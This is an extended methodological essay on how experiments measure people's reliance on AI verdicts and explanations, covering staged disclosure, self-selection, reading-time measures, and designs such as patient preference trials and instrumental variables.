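Requiring people to answer before they see the AI's verdict might make them more attached to their own answer. They may also have less patience for the AI. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) cites the concern that experts who have already put effort into a decision will pay less attention to a recommendation. Either effect would reduce overreliance and increase underreliance.

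Some early evidence supported this idea. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), veterinary radiologists who read an X-ray before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI than those who saw both together. They also found the AI less useful. On a seven-point scale, they rated its contribution to their accuracy at 3.1, compared with 4.4 in the other group, and its contribution to their speed at 2.5, compared with 4.2.

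*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite effect on overreliance. Of the 300 people recruited online, 298 completed the study. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office and judged whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out, based on grades, family background and other data. The AI was wrong about four of the students. Half of the participants saw its verdict immediately, and half had to give their own answer first. About half of each group also saw the three features that best supported the verdict.

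People who answered first had about 58 per cent higher odds of ending up with the AI's answer when it was wrong. Spillner and colleagues suggest that participants who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's suggestion. The study can't confirm this explanation, and the result depends on only four students about whom the AI was wrong. But participants were assigned at random, so the two groups probably didn't differ much to begin with, and the finding is good evidence that requiring people to answer first doesn't always protect them from wrong advice.

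The workflow also affected how explanations related to trust. Participants who saw explanations reported more trust than those who did not when they answered first (3.34 compared with 3.20 on a five-point scale), but less when they saw the verdict immediately (3.09 compared with 3.25). A researcher who tested explanations in only one of these workflows could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

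The radiologists were experts reading images, while Spillner and colleagues' participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. Either difference could explain the conflicting results. In both cases, asking for a first answer changed the behaviour researchers wanted to measure. A two-step experiment therefore shows how often people change their minds after committing to an answer, which may differ from how much they would rely on the same AI if they could consult it straight away.

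### Delayed and optional advice in face matching

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested several ways of withholding information. In their three experiments, participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right on 92.5 per cent of the pairs.

In one experiment, 80 people judged half of the pairs with the AI's verdict on screen from the start. For the other half, they had to press a key to see it, which they did 26.5 per cent of the time. They followed the verdict more often when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically. Overall accuracy was about the same either way, but having to ask made people slightly less accurate on pairs that the AI got right, because they often didn't look at a verdict that would have helped. Kokje and colleagues count this as underreliance, although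 people can't be said to have rejected a correct verdict that they never saw.

Another experiment, with 77 participants, is closer to the second stage of the food study. The verdict was always visible, and for half of the pairs participants had to press a key to see the AI's similarity score for the two faces. They asked for it 12.0 per cent of the time when the verdict was right and 19.9 per cent when it was wrong. Those who asked were less likely to follow the verdict. Kokje and colleagues infer that people ask for a verdict when they are undecided and for a similarity score when they are sceptical of the verdict. This fits the value-of-information example, in which the explanation is worth reading only after a contradiction. But the score is a single number without reasons, so people might respond differently to a real explanation.

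In the last experiment, 86 participants judged some pairs with the AI's verdict on screen from the start. On other pairs, they answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them. Kokje and colleagues report that the second method reduced overreliance from 2.12 to 0.9 per cent of all decisions. The 0.9 per cent leaves out cases in which the participant's first answer matched the AI's wrong answer, which made up another 1.92 per cent of decisions. No verdict appeared in those cases, so nothing prompted the participant to think again. With those cases included, participants ended up with the AI's wrong answer in 2.82 per cent of decisions, more often than when they saw the verdict from the start.

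The paper concludes that delayed or optional advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. Its results support this trade-off when people have to ask for the verdict, but the last experiment shows less overreliance only when counting just the verdicts that people saw. The AI was wrong on only three of the 40 pairs that each participant judged in each condition, so the estimates for wrong verdicts are imprecise.

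### Explanations without a verdict

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether people think about an explanation by measuring how much they learned. Participants saw two meals and chose the one with more of a given nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each nutritional idea came up in three questions. One measured what participants already knew, one came with AI help, and one tested whether they had learned anything. Gajos and Mamykina scored learning as a share of the possible improvement, so a score of 0.5 means a participant improved half as much as she could have.

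| AI help | Learning with AI help | Learning without it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and explanation together | 0.206 | 0.189 |
| Own answer first, then verdict and explanation | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| Explanation only | 0.342 | 0.138 |

All three kinds of help improved people's answers at the time, but only the explanation without a verdict produced significantly more learning than no help. Gajos and Mamykina repeated this result with a new sample. They interpret it to mean that people must think about an explanation to reach their own conclusion, unless they also have a verdict they can act on. Answering first did not help people learn, even though it gave them time to think about the question.

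The evidence for this interpretation is indirect. A separate experiment tested each kind of help, so the comparison between them is weaker than the comparison of each with no help. The screens also differed. Green arrows pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the recommended answer in the other versions, which could have drawn more attention to the explanation. The AI was always right, so the study can't show whether people who see only an explanation are better at resisting a wrong one.

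Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues more broadly against starting with a verdict. He says that a recommendation makes people fixate on one answer, and that for important decisions an AI should instead provide evidence for and against the options a person is considering. Benk and Miller's later experiment gives this some support, because recommendations changed how readily people said that a theme was present, while evidence alone did not.

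If Miller is right, staged disclosure has a drawback for anyone who wants people to think about the reasons. A participant who opens the explanation already knows which answer it supports, so she may read it to check that answer instead of using it to form her own. But researchers who want to study deference need a verdict that people can adopt without reading the reasons.

### The cost of asking

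Each extra stage takes a click and some time, which can deter people from asking. In the earlier example, the participant who was 60 per cent confident gained about 6 points from reading the explanation and lost 4 by asking for it. If a slow page or an awkward layout raised that loss to 7, she would stop asking, although the explanation would be just as useful to her. A low request rate may therefore be due as much to the interface as to a lack of interest in reasons.

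A button labelled "explanation" can also encourage requests, because people may assume that a careful participant is supposed to press it, especially in a study that is plainly about how people use AI. Some requests would then come from a wish to be a good participant rather than from doubt about the verdict. The food study used one interface for everyone, so it can't show how much the effort of asking and the button's wording affected the request rates. Researchers could test this by randomly varying the number of clicks and the button's label, or by showing some participants the explanation automatically and letting them close it.

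## What does each path through the stages reveal?

One of the statements in the food study is "Normal potatoes are more caloric than sweet potatoes". The researchers count it as a myth, but the AI's verdict is "fact". Suppose a participant looks at the verdict, skips the explanation and answers "fact". The experiment records the same path whether she deferred to the AI, already believed the statement, or wanted to read the explanation but was in a hurry.

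If researchers also note whether the final answer matches the verdict, there are five possible paths.

| Path | Obvious reading | Other readings |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without seeing the verdict | She knows the answer | She is confident but mistaken; she doubts the AI; she wants to test herself |
| Sees the verdict only, gives the same answer | She defers to the AI | She already held that answer and was checking it; she had no time for the explanation |
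| Sees the verdict only, gives the other answer | She trusts her own knowledge more | She had decided before looking and was curious; earlier verdicts made her suspicious of the AI |
| Sees both, gives the same answer | The reasons convinced her | She agreed before she opened the explanation; she skimmed it and found its presence reassuring; she couldn't judge it and fell back on the verdict |
| Sees both, gives the other answer | She found a fault in the reasons | She had already rejected the verdict; she misunderstood the explanation |

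Not everyone who answers alone does so because they know the answer. In the food study, participants who answered alone were wrong about 27 per cent of the time, although they may have felt sure. The volunteers also knew they would receive a score at the end, which gave some of them a reason to test themselves.

Confidence is probably related to whether people ask for help, but it is hard to tell which influences the other. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that people who requested help were less confident than those who did not. They suggest that seeking help may undermine self-confidence, but people may equally have asked because they were already unsure. Participants who scored higher on a curiosity questionnaire asked for the AI's help less often, so a request doesn't necessarily indicate curiosity.

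A participant who rejects the verdict may still have relied on the AI. Suppose she would have called the potato statement a fact on her own, but has come to think that this AI is usually wrong. She sees the verdict "fact" and answers "myth" for that reason, so the AI's output changed her answer.

### A tree of 100 statements

The averages that Mei and colleagues report are easier to compare as counts. Out of every 100 statements, participants took these paths:

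- Answered without the verdict: 70
- Answered after seeing the verdict: 30
  - Without opening the explanation: 7
  - After opening the explanation: 23

Participants therefore opened the explanation on 23 per cent of all statements, but on 77 per cent of those whose verdict they had seen (23 out of 30). The higher figure is the relevant one for whether people take a verdict and skip its explanation, because the explanation button appeared only after the verdict. It could suggest that people usually want an AI's reasons, whereas the lower figure could suggest that they have little interest in them. In all, 548 participants, or about 68 per cent, opened at least one explanation.

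The 77 per cent is a share of requests, not of people, so someone who asked for ten verdicts counts ten times as much towards it as someone who asked for one.

At most seven statements in 100 follow the path in which a participant adopts the verdict without looking at the reasons. Participants' answers matched the verdict on 83 per cent of the 30 statements, which is about 25 matches and five mismatches, but Mei and colleagues give only one agreement rate for all 30. Between two and seven of the seven answers could therefore have matched the verdict, depending on how many of the five mismatches came from people who skipped the explanation. Even a match may come from someone who already agreed with the AI.

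### A match is not acceptance

Much of the 83 per cent agreement could have happened without the AI, since participants also matched 67 per cent of the verdicts they did not see. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the AI's, they would have matched about 55 per cent of those verdicts. They matched more because the wrong verdicts tended to be about statements that people often get wrong by themselves.

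Even the remaining difference of 16 percentage points is only a rough guide, because the two rates come from different cases. Nobody knows how often participants would have matched the verdict on their own for the statements they chose to look up.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, assume that people keep an answer when the AI confirms it and switch with some probability when the AI contradicts it. The first half of this assumption is close to the truth in at least one experiment. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found that participants abandoned an answer that the AI had just confirmed in only 0.68 per cent of cases. If m is the share of cases in which a person's own answer would have matched the verdict anyway, and s is the switching rate, then:

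agreement rate = m + (1 − m) × s

Participants in the food study agreed with 83 per cent of the verdicts they looked up, but how often they switched to the AI's answer depends on how many verdicts they would have matched anyway. If they would have matched 67 per cent, they switched on 48 per cent of the statements where they and the AI disagreed. If they looked only when they had no idea, and would have matched half by guessing, they switched on 66 per cent. If they looked mainly to check answers they already shared with the AI, and would have matched 80 per cent, they switched on only 15 per cent.

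This also makes it hard to say when agreement is excessive. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed standard for the right acceptance rate, and lists three tests in use. Applied to the food study, they give different results:

| Reliance is excessive if people accept | Result in the food study |
|---|---|
| More often than the AI is right | Excessive: 83% agreement, 60% of verdicts right |
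| Wrong verdicts more often than right ones | Not excessive: 77% agreement with wrong verdicts, 90% with right ones |
| Wrong verdicts, when they would have been right alone, more often than right verdicts, when they would have been wrong alone | Unknown, because participants gave no first answer |

The test that compares agreement with the AI's accuracy would indicate excessive reliance even when participants had not seen the AI's verdicts. They matched 67 per cent of those verdicts, which is more than the AI's accuracy of 60 per cent.

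### People who "always agreed"

The 395 participants (49 per cent) who agreed with every verdict they chose to see may have done so because they looked at few. If a participant has an 83 per cent chance of agreeing with each verdict, the chance of agreeing with all of them is 83 per cent after one verdict, 57 per cent after three (0.83³) and 16 per cent after ten.

The label also depends on which verdicts a person happened to open. At the study's average rates, someone who opened three correct verdicts would agree with all of them 73 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for someone who opened three incorrect ones.

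Another problem with the 49 per cent is that it is a share of all 810 participants, including some who never asked for a verdict and so never disagreed with one they had seen. The paper does not explain how it classified these people. There were at most about 260 of them, because 548 participants opened at least one explanation and had to see the verdict first.

If there were 260 such people and the 395 includes them all, only about a quarter of those who looked agreed every time. If the 395 includes none of them, the share is about 72 per cent. Either way, people who looked would have seen four or five verdicts on average. If they had an 83 per cent chance of agreeing with each verdict, somewhat under half of the people who saw that many would agree with all of them. So the number of people who looked and always agreed could be lower than chance would produce, or much higher. Other researchers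 could check this in the published data.

### What reading time can and cannot show

Time spent on the explanation doesn't clearly show whether participants weighed the reasons or only opened them. In the food study, each additional point on the 12-point vigilance scale was associated with about half a second more on the explanation, which fits the idea that careful people read for longer. But people with below-average nutrition knowledge took about four seconds longer than those with above-average knowledge, a difference as large as that associated with eight points of vigilance. They may have been more careful, or they may have found the text harder to follow. Together, all the characteristics in the statistical model explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in reading time.

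Spillner and colleagues had planned to study trust, but changed their analysis when they saw how little time people spent on explanations. The analysis covers 283 people who predicted which students would drop out, the same task as in *Not All Trust is the Same*. Each person answered both before and after seeing the AI's verdict. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw which facts about the student had influenced it most, shown as coloured highlights, a bar chart or a written text.

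In 44.8 per cent of cases, participants spent under five seconds on the explanation. If that figure includes the 72 people who had no explanation to read, it overstates how often people skimmed. The median final decision took 5.9 seconds, but the average was 13.2 because a few people took several minutes.

In a later round of the study, Spillner and colleagues hid an attention check in one of the explanations. It told participants to choose the answer that went against both the data and the AI. Of those who passed an ordinary attention check in the final questionnaire, 87 per cent failed the hidden one.

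The result is good evidence that most people did not read every explanation in full, but weaker evidence about how they read explanations in general. The instruction came with the easiest student, and the AI agreed with every participant's first answer, so participants had little reason to read on. A participant who did read it might also have thought the instruction to answer wrongly was a fault in the system.

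Whether the AI agreed with a participant affected reading time throughout the experiment. When the AI confirmed a participant's first answer, the final decision took 54 per cent as long as when it contradicted that answer. A participant who spends little time on an explanation may therefore have already agreed with the AI rather than deferred to it.

Final answers that took under two seconds were right 75.1 per cent of the time, compared with 66.8 per cent for those that took over 20 seconds. Extra thought probably didn't cause the mistakes, because people are likely to take longer over students who are hard to judge and over AI verdicts that contradict their own view.

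Psychologists have found the same difficulty outside research on AI. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, criticise inferring that a choice was intuitive because it was fast. In the two data sets they examined, neither type of choice was consistently faster once they accounted for how strongly people preferred one option. Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017), in *Slower is not always better*, timed 391 people on three reasoning problems that each have a tempting wrong answer, and found only a weak correlation between time and accuracy.

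Researchers can make reading time more informative by comparing similar cases. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) analyses decision time only where the participant's first answer differed from the AI's, and it separates cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. This excludes decisions that were quick because the participant already agreed with the AI, though a long pause could still mean care or confusion.

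### How researchers can narrow the readings

The most useful addition would be to ask participants for a first answer and a confidence rating before the verdict appears. Suppose one participant is certain that the potato statement is a fact, while another guesses that it is a myth. Both then see the verdict and answer "fact" without opening the explanation. Only the second participant has switched, and she did so without seeing any reasons, so she is much more likely to have deferred to the AI. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, participants switched in 42.9 per cent of cases where the AI contradicted them.

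*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes, as a precondition for measuring reliance, that researchers know the person's own prediction and that the person consulted the AI before deciding. In the tree of 100 statements, participants did not consult the AI on 70, and researchers do not know the participants' own predictions on the other 30. Asking for a first answer would supply those predictions, but it can change how people use the verdict. Researchers could limit this effect by asking for a first answer on only a random selection of statements, then comparing the paths on those statements with the paths on the rest.

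A confidence rating at the end is a poor substitute for recording each stage. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026), 917 people answered questions about news and history with access to short videos. Two groups could also ask an AI assistant, which gave one of those groups false answers in the last of three rounds. In that round, people in the misled group who had not watched the relevant part of the video were right only about 20 per cent of the time, yet average confidence stayed at around 4.5 out of 5 in every group.

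The same experiment shows how researchers can test an interpretation of people's behaviour by changing something that should affect it. Møller and colleagues recorded the order in which people used the assistant and the videos. For short videos, people asked the AI and then checked the video in 7.9 per cent of answers with the helpful assistant and 15.7 per cent with the deceptive one. For longer videos, the share rose from 9.9 to 13.8 per cent. Most people didn't check even when the assistant was deceptive. But if those who did had checked only out of habit, false answers would have made no difference, so at least some of the checking must have come from doubt about what the AI had said.

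Researchers can also ask participants what they based their decisions on. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants judged factual claims with an AI's help and could click on boxes to reveal the evidence. After each decision, they marked whether they had relied on the AI's verdict, its stated certainty, its explanation, the evidence, their own knowledge or something else. Researchers can use these answers to distinguish people who opened an explanation and used it from people who opened it but relied on what they knew. This method depends on participants noticing and reporting their reasons accurately, and being asked may make them pay more attention to the explanation next time.

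That experiment also made acceptance a separate action, because participants chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. The food study's "Use the AI decision" button had a similar purpose, but participants rarely used it. Even frequent use would leave some doubt about whether people relied on the AI, because someone who already agreed with it might press the button for convenience.

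When participants have given no first answer, researchers can try to estimate it. Tejeda and colleagues had 60 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and chair. Each person worked through 48 images with the AI's suggestions on screen, then 16 without them, and repeated this four times. The unaided images let the researchers estimate each person's ability and each image's difficulty:

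log[p ÷ (1 − p)] = s × a − d

Here p is the probability that the person would classify the image correctly alone, a is her ability, d is the image's difficulty, and s is how strongly ability affects success on that image. The researchers could use p and her final answers on the aided images to estimate how often she switched to the AI's suggestion, although they never observed a switch directly.

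To check the method, Tejeda and colleagues had another 75 people give an answer for each image before seeing the AI's suggestion. The estimated and observed switching rates differed somewhat in size but followed the same pattern. People switched more when they were unsure and the AI was confident, and when the AI was more accurate overall. Participants learned the right answer after every image, which helped them judge how good the AI was. The method may work less well without that feedback, which participants in the food study did not receive until the end.

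Other models account for differences between people. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) starts from an average model of how people decide alone and adjusts it to an individual when some of her first decisions are available. *Mix and Match* treats participants as belonging to several types, each with its own way of using AI advice, and estimates the types from limited data. This could help in a study where each person sees about three verdicts, but with so few choices per person, the results will depend heavily on the types the researchers allow for.

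None of these models would show which reading of the food study is correct without further data. Tejeda and colleagues decided which images people classified alone, so the unaided answers were a fair guide to how the same people would have classified the other images without the AI. In the food study, participants chose when to answer alone, and they may have done so mainly on statements they found easy. To use the same method with staged disclosure, researchers would have to withhold the AI on some randomly chosen statements.

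## How can the effect of the AI's help be separated from the choice to ask for it?

People tend to ask for help when they are unsure, so the cases where they see an AI's verdict already differ from the rest. This problem is called self-selection. A participant who asks for help with the hard food statements and answers the easy ones alone may do worse on the hard ones, even if the help improved her answers.

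In the food study, some participants were more likely than others to ask for a verdict, just as some statements were more likely to be looked up. In Mei and colleagues' statistical model, participants who rated their nutrition knowledge as average had about 81 per cent higher odds of asking than those who rated it above average. Comparing each participant's aided statements with their own unaided ones would remove such differences between people, but not the differences between the statements they looked up and the ones they did not.

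Being unsure is also different from being wrong. The statements that came with wrong verdicts were harder, but participants asked for the verdict on them only slightly more often (31 per cent, against 29 per cent for the others). This may be because people can be confident in popular but mistaken beliefs. People who ask probably have more doubts, but researchers cannot assume that they would have been guessing without the verdict.

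### What the food study's figures allow

The figures in this example are calculated from stated assumptions and are not results that the study reports. Participants were right on 90 per cent of statements when they saw a right verdict and 23 per cent when they saw a wrong one. If 60 per cent of the verdicts they looked at were right, as in the study overall, their accuracy with the verdict was 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 23, or 63.2 per cent. The same calculation for statements they answered alone, using 84 and 57 per cent, gives 73.2 per cent, so the AI seems to have lowered their accuracy by 10 percentage points.

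Whether it did depends on how they would have answered the looked-up statements without it:

| Assumed unaided accuracy on the looked-up statements | Effect of the AI's help |
|---|---|
| 73.2%, the same as on the other statements | Loss of 10.0 points |
| 63.2% | None |
| 50%, the same as guessing | Gain of 13.2 points |

The AI helped participants if their accuracy without it would have been below 63.2 per cent, and harmed them if it would have been higher. "Help" here means whatever they chose to see, which included the explanation in about three out of four cases.

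Researchers could adjust for the difficulty of each statement and for what participants said about their knowledge. But changing the experiment is a better solution, because researchers have no record of how confident a participant felt about a particular statement when she decided whether to ask, and that confidence may matter most.

### A group that never sees the AI

Participants in a choice arm decide whether to see the AI's output, while the experimenter decides for those in an assigned arm. The food study had only a choice arm. Suppose researchers repeated it, randomly assigned half of the participants to an arm without AI, and found that this half scored 68 per cent.

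Because chance decided who went into which arm, people in the choice arm would also have scored about 68 per cent without the AI. They answered 70 per cent of their statements alone and got 73.2 per cent of those right, which accounts for 51.2 of the 68 points. The other 16.8 points must come from the 30 per cent of statements that they looked up:

askers' unaided accuracy = (68 − 0.7 × 73.2) ÷ 0.3 ≈ 56 per cent

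With the AI they scored 63.2 per cent on those statements, a gain of about 7 points. The same gain can be calculated more simply from overall accuracy, which was 70.2 per cent in the choice arm, 2.2 points higher than in the arm without AI. The whole difference comes from 30 per cent of the statements, so the gain on those was 2.2 ÷ 0.3, or 7.3 points.

This method comes from medicine and political science. *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self‐Selection* (Gaines and Kuklinski, 2011) proposed keeping random assignment and adding a group whose members choose their own condition. Researchers can then estimate a treatment's effect separately for people who would choose it and people who would not. Gaines and Kuklinski applied the method to political attack advertisements. *When Audiences Can Tune Out* (Srinivasan, 2025) traces the idea to a 1989 proposal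 by Rücker, which medical researchers took up as the patient preference trial.

The calculation assumes that a person answers a statement equally well whether she has declined the AI's help or never had the AI. Statisticians call this the assumption of no design effect. It could fail because someone with a help button may think less hard, even about statements where she never presses it. Suppose the button lowers accuracy on those statements by 2 points. People in the arm without AI would then score 75.2 per cent on them, so the askers' unaided accuracy would be 51 per cent and their gain would be 12 points rather than 7. Dividing by the share of statements people looked up magnifies any such error, and magnifies it more when fewer people ask.

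Verdicts can also affect answers to other statements. A participant who learns from one explanation that body weight depends on total calories may use this when she answers the next statement alone. The calculation would then attribute the AI's contribution to the wrong statements.

### Groups that always see the verdict

An arm without AI shows what the help did for people who wanted it. To find out what it would do for everyone else, researchers need an arm that always sees the verdict. Suppose that the AI gives verdicts without explanations, and that the three arms produce these invented results:

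| Arm | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never sees the verdict | 68.0% |
| Chooses, and looks 30% of the time | 70.2% |
| Always sees the verdict | 66.0% |

Comparing the two assigned arms suggests that seeing the verdict lowers accuracy by 2 points on average. The always-see arm differs from the choice arm only on the 70 per cent of statements that people would have answered alone. On those statements, the verdict changes accuracy by (66 − 70.2) ÷ 0.7, a loss of 6 points, whereas people gained 7.3 points when they wanted the verdict. An experiment that showed everyone the verdict would therefore poorly predict what happens when people can choose. Kokje and colleagues' face-matching experiment always showed the verdict in one condition and showed it on request in another, but estimating the gain for people who asked would also require pairs judged without any AI.

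Explanations make the problem harder because participants then have three options: no help, the verdict alone, or the verdict with its explanation. *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials* (Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2019) shows that combining choice and assignment gives an exact answer for people who would choose a particular option if there are only two options, but gives only a range if there are three or more, unless researchers make further assumptions.

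The paths participants took in the food study show why. Out of every 100 statements, they looked at the verdict alone on 7 and opened the explanation on 23. The invented arm without AI implies that they would have been right on 16.8 of those 30 by themselves, but it doesn't show how the 16.8 divide between the two groups. Their unaided accuracy on the 23 could be anywhere from about 42 per cent, if they would have been right on all seven verdict-only statements, to about 73 per cent, if they would have been wrong on all seven. Their accuracy after reading the explanation could therefore be higher or lower than it would have been without help.

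Knox and colleagues narrow the range by asking all participants what they would choose before assigning them to an arm. They tried this in 2014 on 3,023 American adults, using television clips, two from political shows with opposite leanings and two from entertainment programmes. Participants said which programme they would watch, then answered unrelated questions so that naming a preference would have less influence on what they did later. The researchers then randomly selected who would watch an assigned clip and who would pick one.

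To use the stated preferences, Knox and colleagues calculate how much the result would change if people who say they would choose a programme differed by a given amount from people who actually choose it. Treating the two groups as the same would be simpler, but they consider that a strong assumption because people often misjudge or misreport what they would do. An experiment on AI help could ask participants in every arm whether they would want the explanation, then use the choice arm to check how well the answers match what participants do.

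Staged disclosure allows a simpler solution. When a participant asks for the verdict, the experimenter can randomize whether the explanation appears automatically, is unavailable, or appears only if the participant presses a button. Each stage then has two options, and the exact formula applies to the second stage as well. This works only if participants can't predict which condition they will get, because someone who expects no explanation may not ask for the verdict.

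An always-see arm also can't make people pay attention to the verdict. In *Selective trials*, Chassang, Padró i Miquel and Snowberg (2012) analyse experiments in which the outcome depends on effort that researchers can't observe, and argue that this limits how far the results apply elsewhere. Experiments with an AI's verdict fit this description, because a participant who didn't want the verdict may glance at it and carry on. The arm therefore measures the effect of displaying the verdict, which may be smaller than the effect of considering it.

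### Letting a request change the odds

Chassang and colleagues propose selective trials, which extend the randomised trial by letting participants' choices influence their chance of treatment. In an experiment on AI help, asking for the verdict could raise the probability of seeing it from 20 to 80 per cent. Some people who asked would then not see it, and some who didn't ask would see it anyway. Researchers could compare answers given with and without the verdict, separately for people who asked for it and people who didn't.

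The simplest version withholds half of the requested verdicts at random and never shows one that wasn't requested. Researchers can then measure the askers' unaided accuracy without inferring it from a separate arm. But a refusal may itself affect how participants answer. They may be annoyed and answer carelessly, or think harder because they had counted on the help. Researchers should also tell participants in advance that some requests will be refused, which may discourage them from asking.

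Srinivasan objects that designs built on a single choice treat someone who badly wants an option the same as someone who mildly prefers it, and that their results depend on the alternative. In a food experiment, a different group of people would ask the AI if the alternative were a web search instead of nothing. In his own design, people name the lowest payment they would accept to take part in the treatment. The computer then draws a wage at random, and they take part only if the wage is above the payment they named, which gives them a reason to answer honestly.

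Srinivasan tested this design on 883 Americans with advertisements about gun control. An advertisement in favour of gun control had little effect on average, but made the issue a higher priority for the people most willing to watch. Under simplifying assumptions, he calculates that estimating effects separately for more and less willing people takes a third as much data with this design as with a choice design. For an AI verdict, researchers could ask participants how much of their bonus they would give up to see it. The procedure is hard to understand, though, and Srinivasan screened out people who twice failed questions about how it worked. People whose price is too high also drop out, so the design can't measure the effect on those most averse to the treatment.

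### Making it easier or harder to ask

Researchers can let participants choose but randomly vary how easy it is to ask for the AI's help. Ease of access is then an instrument, meaning something that changes whether people receive a treatment and affects the outcome only through that treatment. *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, working paper 1993, journal article 1996) used the Vietnam draft lottery this way. Men who served differed from men who did not, but random lottery numbers set their priority for the draft, so those numbers could help estimate the effect of military service on mortality.

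Suppose that on half of the food statements, chosen at random for each participant, the verdict is one click away. On the other half, she must first copy out a short code. The invented results are:

| | Easy to ask | Hard to ask | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for the verdict | 45% | 15% | 30 points |
| Answered correctly | 71.0% | 68.6% | 2.4 points |

If the code affects accuracy only by deterring requests, the 2.4 points must come from the 30 per cent of cases in which it made the difference between looking and not looking:

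effect of the verdict = difference in accuracy ÷ difference in requests = 2.4 ÷ 30 per cent = 8 points

In a simpler example from EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a treatment group did 40 units better than a control group, although only 80 per cent of the treatment group took the treatment. The effect on those who took it was therefore 40 ÷ 0.8, or 50 units.

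The 8 points apply only to cases in which ease of access determined whether people looked at the verdict. In the example, the method doesn't measure the effect in the 15 per cent of cases where people would look regardless, or in the 55 per cent where they wouldn't look either way. Imbens and Angrist (1994) therefore call the result a local average treatment effect. Somebody put off by having to copy out a short code probably wants the verdict less than somebody who copies it, so the estimate may differ from the 7.3 points for everyone who asked in the choice arm, even if both are correct.

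Imbens and Rubin list four conditions for this formula in *Estimating Outcome Distributions for Compliers in Instrumental Variable Models*. One is random assignment, which the experimenter can guarantee. Another is that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person. This is usually safe to assume when people work alone, but if access varies from statement to statement, a verdict on one may affect the answer to the next. Giving each participant the same level of access throughout avoids this problem but makes the comparison less precise.

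The exclusion restriction requires that ease of access affect accuracy only through requests. Copying a code takes time, and a participant might use that time to reconsider the statement. If the extra thought alone raised accuracy in the hard condition by 1 point, the difference between the conditions would fall from 2.4 to 1.4 points, and the estimated effect from 8 to 4.7. Jones (2015), in *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models*, argues that this restriction is especially likely to fail among people who would always or never take the treatment. Here, a participant who always looks may take a verdict more seriously after having to copy a code to see it. Researchers can reduce the problem by making the two versions equally long. For example, participants could copy a code for every statement, before the answer buttons on some and before the verdict on others.

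Monotonicity is the condition that nobody asks only when asking is hard. A participant could break it by ignoring a prominent button but asking, out of curiosity, for a verdict hidden behind a code. De Chaisemartin (2017) warns that such people, whom statisticians call defiers, can make the estimate very misleading. Suppose that in 35 per cent of cases the participant asks only when it is easy, and in 5 per cent only when it is hard. If the verdict improves accuracy by 5 points in the larger group and 20 in the smaller one, the estimate is (0.35 × 5 − 0.05 × 20) ÷ 0.3, or 2.5 points, which is less than the gain in either group.

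A single measure of ease can't separate the effect of the verdict from that of the explanation. *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs* (2026) describes a design for several options, in which researchers ask people for their favourite and then assign them an option they may decline. If everyone who declines takes their stated favourite instead, researchers can compare each alternative with the favourite among people who accept that alternative. A participant whose favourite is no help could break this assumption by accepting a verdict with an explanation and reading only the verdict.

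### A first answer from everyone

Researchers can also avoid a separate arm by having all participants answer before they can ask for the AI's verdict. Suppose people were right at first on 56 per cent of the statements they then asked about, and on 63.2 per cent after the AI's help. The gain is again about 7 points. With this design, researchers can also count how many answers people changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, which they can't do by comparing arms.

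Comparing people's answers before and after they get the AI's help assumes that their first answers are the ones they would have given with no second chance. People who know they can revise may try less hard at first, which makes the help look more effective than it was. Researchers can pay for both first and final answers, and check whether first answers are as accurate as those from a group without AI. People can also improve just by looking at a statement twice. If accuracy rose by 7 points with the AI's help and by 2 points in a group that revised without it, only about 5 of the 7 points would be due to the AI.

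It also assumes that answering first doesn't change who asks or how they use the verdict, which is doubtful given the conflicting results on radiologists and on predictions about students. Researchers could ask for first answers on only some statements, then compare how often people request help on those statements and on the rest. A large difference would mean that the first answers describe a different group of requests from the one the researchers wanted to study.

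### Wrong verdicts and real stakes

The share of wrong verdicts affects every estimate of the AI's help. If the food study's four accuracy figures had stayed the same but 90 per cent of the verdicts had been right, participants would have scored 83.3 per cent with the verdict and 81.3 per cent without it. The apparent loss of 10 points would have become a gain of 2. The two scores would be equal if 85 per cent of verdicts were right. This calculation only reweights the results, and people might use a more accurate AI differently. But it shows why researchers should report results for right and wrong verdicts separately, so that readers can work out what the results would imply for an AI with a different error rate.

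When the AI makes errors at a realistic rate, participants see few of them, because they see only the verdicts they ask for. If participants judge ten statements each, ask for the verdict on 30 per cent of them, and one verdict in ten is wrong, they see an average of 0.3 wrong verdicts each. At the food study's rate of four wrong verdicts in ten, the average is 1.2. But people who keep noticing errors may stop asking, so raising the error rate can change the behaviour that researchers want to measure.

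The stakes affect who asks for help. The food study's stakes were hypothetical, and a bonus for right answers would probably have led people with milder doubts to ask too. The average gain among askers might then have fallen, even with the same AI and statements. A result from an unpaid experiment may not carry over to work where mistakes have serious consequences. Randomly varying the bonus would show how much the stakes matter, but the bonus would be a poor instrument for estimating the effect of the AI's help because it also gives people a reason to try harder on statements they answer alone.

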